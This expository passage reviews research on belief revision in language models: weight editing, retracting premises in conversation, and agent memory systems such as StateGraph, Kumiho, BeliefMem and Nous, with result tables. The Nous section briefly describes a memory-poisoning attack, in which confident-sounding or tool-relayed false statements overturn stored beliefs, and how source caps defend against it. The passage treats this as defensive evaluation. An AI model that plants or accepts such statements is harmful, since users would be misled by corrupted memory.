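Five of these concern what a model should believe after an edit. The right response to new evidence depends on the model's other beliefs, which researchers had not checked in editing studies. An edit can also leave several possibilities open. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they may both be American, Canadian, or from a third country. Logic alone doesn't determine which, just as it didn't determine the choice between the robot's battery reading and its rule. Engineers would like to change any belief, but nobody can check whether an edit saying the moon is made of cheese has worked, because nobody knows what else would be true if it were. An edit like "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or any evidence, so the model has no basis for deciding whether to resist it. Working out every consequence of an edit also takes computing time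 that an agent may need for its other goals.

Three more problems concern the tests. If a model learns that a new species is a vertebrate, someone must decide how probable it now is that the species is venomous, and experts may disagree. Some test sentences, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to count as true or false. Most tests replace a true answer with a false one, although engineers mainly want to correct errors, which earlier work found harder. The last four problems concern whether a language model has beliefs to edit.

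To get a case with a definite right answer, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They took people and facts from Wikidata and generated simple sentences in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects which occupation they probably have. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on these sentences, and it memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, to serve as an ideal reasoner. It calculates the probability of an occupation by adding up over all schools:

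P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

An edit counts as strong new evidence about the school, and the formula updates the occupation to match. One edit changed the university of a woman named Grace Stone Coates to one in San Salvador, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited language model gave the new university a high probability but did not update her occupation to match. It didn't even come to accept the sentence stating that the claim about the university is true.

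This was typical. When an edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, the edited model got the edited fact right every time and the second fact right 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. When the robot adds a sentence to its list, its inference procedure finds the new consequences the next time somebody asks, but the edited model had no such procedure.

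Hase and colleagues used a single editing method and a very small model, which had not learned the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" even before the edit. They thought a larger model might do better. But earlier tests on ordinary language models had found similar failures, even for consequences that follow from an edit with certainty. All these results date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show what is possible today.

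### Taking back a premise

Correcting something in a conversation does not change the model's weights. The model only has to take the correction into account. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a simple task in which a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again.

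The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In a second version of the task, somebody else has the highest score, so the answer should change. Withdrawing the statement is a contraction rather than a revision, because it doesn't mean that B lacks priority. The first version is like the case of the robot that could still deliver after its battery reading failed, because a spare robot was free.

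The experiment tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion weights. All ten answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same.

The models seem to have rejected the candidate along with the reason for choosing it. Some of their written explanations show this directly, comparing only the two other candidates. A model that simply repeated its earlier answer would have had the opposite pattern, with perfect scores when the answer should stay and zero when it should change. A knowledge base doesn't make the models' mistake, because it derives its conclusions again from the remaining sentences.

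Individual models varied widely around the average. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, was right in 91.1% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, while Qwen3 with 14 billion was right in 17.1%. Qwen3 with 4 billion was right in 29.2%, so a larger model isn't always better at this.

Park and colleagues also used three existing sets of problems. In one, the model has to work out where a person is from reports of their movements. In the other two, it has to decide whether a statement follows from a list of premises. The table shows the ten models' average accuracy in per cent, first when they answered directly and then when they wrote a short reason before the second answer.

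| Task | First answer | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with a reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Finding a person | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models got many of the problems wrong even before any withdrawal. Also, whenever the answer should change, the new answer is "Unknown". A model that tends to say "Unknown" after any withdrawal will do well in those cases and badly when the answer should stay the same, which would explain the figures for FOLIO.

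Having the models write a reason helped in every task when the answer should stay the same, but they still got a quarter of the candidate problems wrong. Instructions helped much less. Five of the models received advice such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported", which nearly states the solution. Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to answer carefully.

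Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of a task, worked far better. After 1,000 examples of the candidate task, all five models were right at least 98.8% of the time when the answer should stay the same, and Qwen3 with 14 billion weights went from 17.1% to 99.8%. But these models improved by only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks. They may have learned how this puzzle works rather than how to reconsider evidence in general.

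None of the ten models is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. There is some reason to expect frontier models to do better. Most of them can reason at length before they answer, and writing even a brief reason raised the small models' overall accuracy on the candidate task from 69.9% to 83.2%, although all of the gain came from cases where the answer should stay the same. Measuring how much better frontier models do would require testing them.

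### Working out what depends on what

An external memory has a related problem. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user is free on Friday afternoon and has concluded that a review meeting at 3 pm that day is feasible. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. If the system corrects only the note that the user is free, it will keep the conclusion about the meeting, and the assistant may book it. The same problem arose for the robot when a programmer stored d, "the robot can deliver today", as a belief in its own right.

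In Doyle's truth maintenance system, the problem solver supplied a reason for each conclusion. In an ordinary conversation nobody does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, describe StateGraph, a memory system that tries to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, using a language model for the judgements involved. It works as follows:

1. It compares each new message with the stored notes and marks those that the message contradicts or replaces.
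2. It collects pairs of notes that might depend on each other, for example because they concern the same event, because the assistant inferred one from the other, or because the user wrote "since" or "because".
3. For each pair, it asks the model a counterfactual question: if the first note were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same, would the second still hold? If not, the link is strict. If the first note supports the second but the second could survive without it, the link is weak. If the first makes no difference, there is no link.
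4. Starting from the notes that have failed, it follows the links. It withdraws a note that has lost a strict link, unless the note has other support. If a note has lost a weak link and has no other support, the system marks it as uncertain.

As in Doyle's system, the other support must not be circular. The third step prevents the system from treating every related note as dependent. Two notes about the same meeting can be true or false independently of each other, and a plan can depend on a travel booking that shares no words with it.

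The counterfactual question closely resembles Spohn's definition of a reason and has similar difficulty with the robot that has two ways to deliver. Since either way is enough, the battery reading and the note about the spare robot each have only a weak link to d. If both then fail, StateGraph marks d as uncertain. But it doesn't follow weak links further, so it would leave in place whatever the robot had concluded from d, such as a promise to the customer. Doyle's system would have withdrawn the promise too.

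Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases in which a change has consequences, sometimes three or more steps away. In 17 of them, something that looks affected should be kept. They scored each system by an F1 measure, which is high only if the system withdraws most of the conclusions it should and few that it shouldn't. Their main comparison was with CUPMem, another memory system that looks for notes a new message has made outdated.

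| Distance from the change | StateGraph | CUPMem | CUPMem with StateGraph's propagation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 82.7 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| 2 steps | 79.3 | 62.9 | 70.4 |
| 3 or more steps | 75.1 | 49.1 | 61.7 |

StateGraph's lead grows from 6.9 points at one step to 26.0 at three or more. The last column suggests that following dependencies accounts for much of it. When the experimenters left out the counterfactual question and followed every candidate link, the share of notes that the system wrongly withdrew rose from 5.2% to 19.0%.

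All the systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. When this model revised from the full history without a graph, it scored 64.2 at one step and 25.7 at three or more. The model is newer than the ten in the retraction experiment, and its scores suggest that having all the text is not enough to trace a long chain of consequences, at least without extended reasoning.

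The evidence for StateGraph is thin. Only ten of the cases have consequences three or more steps away. Wang and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and built their own version of CUPMem. They did not record how many runs each figure is based on, and they ran no significance tests. StateGraph's search for candidate links found only 62.5% of the true dependencies. The same language model proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes. People find the task hard too, as two annotators who labelled the same cases agreed only moderately on the type of dependency.

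### Can a memory satisfy the postulates?

Kumiho, a commercial memory system described by Young Bin Park (2026) in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, is instead based on the theory of belief change. Each item in the memory has a series of unchangeable versions, and a movable tag points to the current one. The assistant's current beliefs are the contents of all the tagged versions, which form a belief base. To revise an item, the system writes a new version and moves the tag to it. To give up a claim, it removes the tag from every version that contains the claim. The old versions stay in storage, so an engineer can look up what the assistant believed at an earlier date.

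Park gives proofs of five AGM postulates for revision, adapted to belief bases: Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. For contraction, Park gives proofs of Relevance and Core-retainment. Park leaves the two supplementary postulates open and rejects Recovery, because adding a claim back doesn't restore whatever else was in the archived version.

The proofs cover only beliefs that consist of an item, a field and a value, such as ⟨color-preference, summary, "prefers cool tones"⟩. The logic treats the value as a string of characters, so two different beliefs can never imply or contradict each other. This makes some of the proofs easy. Equivalent beliefs must be identical, which gives Extensionality, and any collection of these beliefs is consistent. But it also makes "prefers warm tones" consistent with "prefers cool tones".

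That creates a problem for Vacuity, under which an agent must keep all its old beliefs if the new one doesn't conflict with them. In Park's example, a user who used to prefer warm tones now says they prefer cool ones, and Kumiho replaces the first belief with the second. This is sensible, but it violates Vacuity because the two beliefs are compatible in the logic of the proofs. A rule that an item has only one summary at a time would make them incompatible, but beliefs would then no longer be independent of one another, and the proof of Consistency would need a different argument.

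The proofs of Relevance and Core-retainment also have a gap. Suppose one version contains two facts about a client, that she wants to meet on Friday and that she drinks tea. If the assistant gives up the first, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version and loses the second too. Both postulates allow this only if the fact about tea could help imply the one about Friday. Park concedes that adding such a belief back "does not by itself restore" the one given up, but treats being stored together as enough of a connection. The robot lost its parcel in the same way when its engineer typed two facts on one line. Storing only one belief in each version, which Park mentions as an option, avoids the problem.

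Kumiho also does not detect claims that follow from several beliefs together. If b and b→d are in separate versions and the assistant has to give up d, the system finds no version that contains d, so it removes nothing. Park describes this as deliberate, since finding such combinations would require computing logical consequences.

The proofs apply only after the language model has turned a user's words into items, fields and values. The model might file a preference for cool colours under "color-preference" one day and under "design-style" another. Correcting the first entry would then leave the second unchanged without violating any postulate. Park acknowledges this and treats it as a matter of writing good instructions for the model. But recognising that two remarks are about the same thing is a large part of revising beliefs from text, and the postulates don't guarantee that the model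 will do it.

Kumiho stores links between dependent items. When the colour preference changes, it can report that the user's earth-tone palette depended on the old one. It then leaves the language model to decide whether to withdraw the palette. On a test of remembering unstated constraints from long conversations, Kumiho scored 93.3% in the company's own run and in the mid-80s when the makers of the test repeated it. The best earlier result was 45.7%. The paper attributes Kumiho's scores to better indexing and ranking of notes, so they aren't evidence for the postulates.

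### Keeping rival claims with weights

When Kumiho writes a new version, the old claim loses all its influence. Other systems keep competing claims side by side and score each by how well it is supported. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Belief Memory* why this might help. Suppose an online service fails to respond several times, and an assistant records that it has shut down. The assistant then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the service was only overloaded for an hour. Their system, BeliefMem, would store both explanations.

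When an observation supports a claim, BeliefMem raises the claim's number p according to the strength s of the new evidence, up to a limit of 0.99:

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

A claim at 0.7 that receives support of strength 0.5 rises to 0.85. If an observation supports a rival claim instead, the first claim drops to 0.25, however much evidence it had before. The system is therefore less cautious than it seems, because an observation that supports only one of the claims always ranks that claim first. Its advantage is that the older claim remains visible and can recover. Liao and colleagues state that the numbers are not calibrated probabilities. They are based on a language model's estimates, and the numbers for rival claims need not add up to 1.

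An assistant with BeliefMem completed 58.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with 54.0% for one with the best rival memory. When the experimenters planted false notes, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests Singh's system, Nous, which stores probabilities that add up to 1 and updates them by Bayes' rule. On 385 questions about long conversations, Nous did no better than a simple program that always uses the latest statement. People in these conversations rarely contradicted themselves, so there were few conflicts to resolve.

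Nous needed a reliability estimate for each statement. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a parcel is in room 3 and thinks it is otherwise in room 5. If a colleague who is right 95% of the time reports that it is in room 5, the probability of room 5 rises from 10% to 68%. If the colleague is right only half the time, the probability stays at 10%. Singh had a language model estimate reliability from wording, with a low value for "maybe" and a high one for "confirmed". In 48 invented scenarios where confident speakers were usually right, Nous answered every question correctly. The program that accepts the latest statement got 67%, and a language model that read all the statements in order got 90%. In another 12 scenarios, where the confident statements were false, Nous got every answer wrong.

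An attacker can exploit this by sounding confident. Singh therefore capped the reliability of each statement according to its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from an untrusted website could not overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones, because when there are two possibilities, reports that are right at most half the time are never evidence for what they say, however many arrive. But the protection failed completely when the same false statements arrived through a trusted tool, unless the system kept track of their origin. The cap also made the system ignore true corrections from untrusted sources, which reduced its accuracy on the contradiction scenarios from 100% to 54%.

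A probabilistic memory therefore does not need the rule that the newest message wins, but someone has to decide whom to trust, as in credibility-limited revision. Both systems also update each attribute separately, so if the robot becomes less sure of its battery, its confidence that it can deliver does not change. StateGraph would follow that link, but it has only coarse grades of support. The Bayesian model used as the standard for model editing follows such links and has finer grades, but its designers specified every dependency in its world by hand.

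### Does a language model have beliefs to revise?

Some researchers deny that a language model has beliefs of its own. Its training text comes from millions of authors who disagree, and a model has to represent what a particular author would say to predict that text well. On this view, which Hase and colleagues take from Jacob Andreas, the only beliefs are those of the characters the model simulates in a given context. If so, an engineer who edits the weights can't tell whose belief has changed. This could explain why an edit changes the model's answer to one wording of a question but not to another.

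On another view, a language model is a kind of database. A database doesn't aim at truth, so if its contents conflict, the people who filled it are at fault, and expecting it to revise itself would be a mistake.

After training a model to predict text, developers also train it on human judgements of its answers, which rewards it, at least to some extent, for being truthful and not contradicting itself. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues, who include Hofweber, leave the question open because nobody knows how far such training turns a simulator of many authors into something with a single view.

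Even a model with beliefs may have no way to revise them. Neither kind of training requires a model to take in new facts over time, so a few more steps of the same training won't necessarily produce anything like revision. One contrary finding is that, during fine-tuning, models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative, which looks like a rudimentary form of weighing evidence.

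It is also unclear what would count as a model's degree of belief. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 100%. An engineer who adjusts one may leave the other unchanged.

The retraction experiment is consistent with either side. Levi would say that a model which accepts the scores and the rule is committed to answering B, and fails to meet that commitment when it answers A. But this assumes that the model is an agent with commitments. If the model only continues a text in which somebody has just expressed doubt about B, it has not broken any commitment, but its answer is still wrong, and the error is the same for someone who relies on it.

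With an external memory, a designer can avoid part of this dispute by stipulating that the assistant should act on the current notes, much as Newell regarded knowledge as a specification of what a system should be able to do. The assistant may still fail to act on them. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes the memory that a system stores from the information that guides its behaviour. An outdated or misapplied note can influence an answer without the user noticing, even if the corrected note is in the store. The paper therefore argues that users should be able to inspect and correct the information behind an answer.
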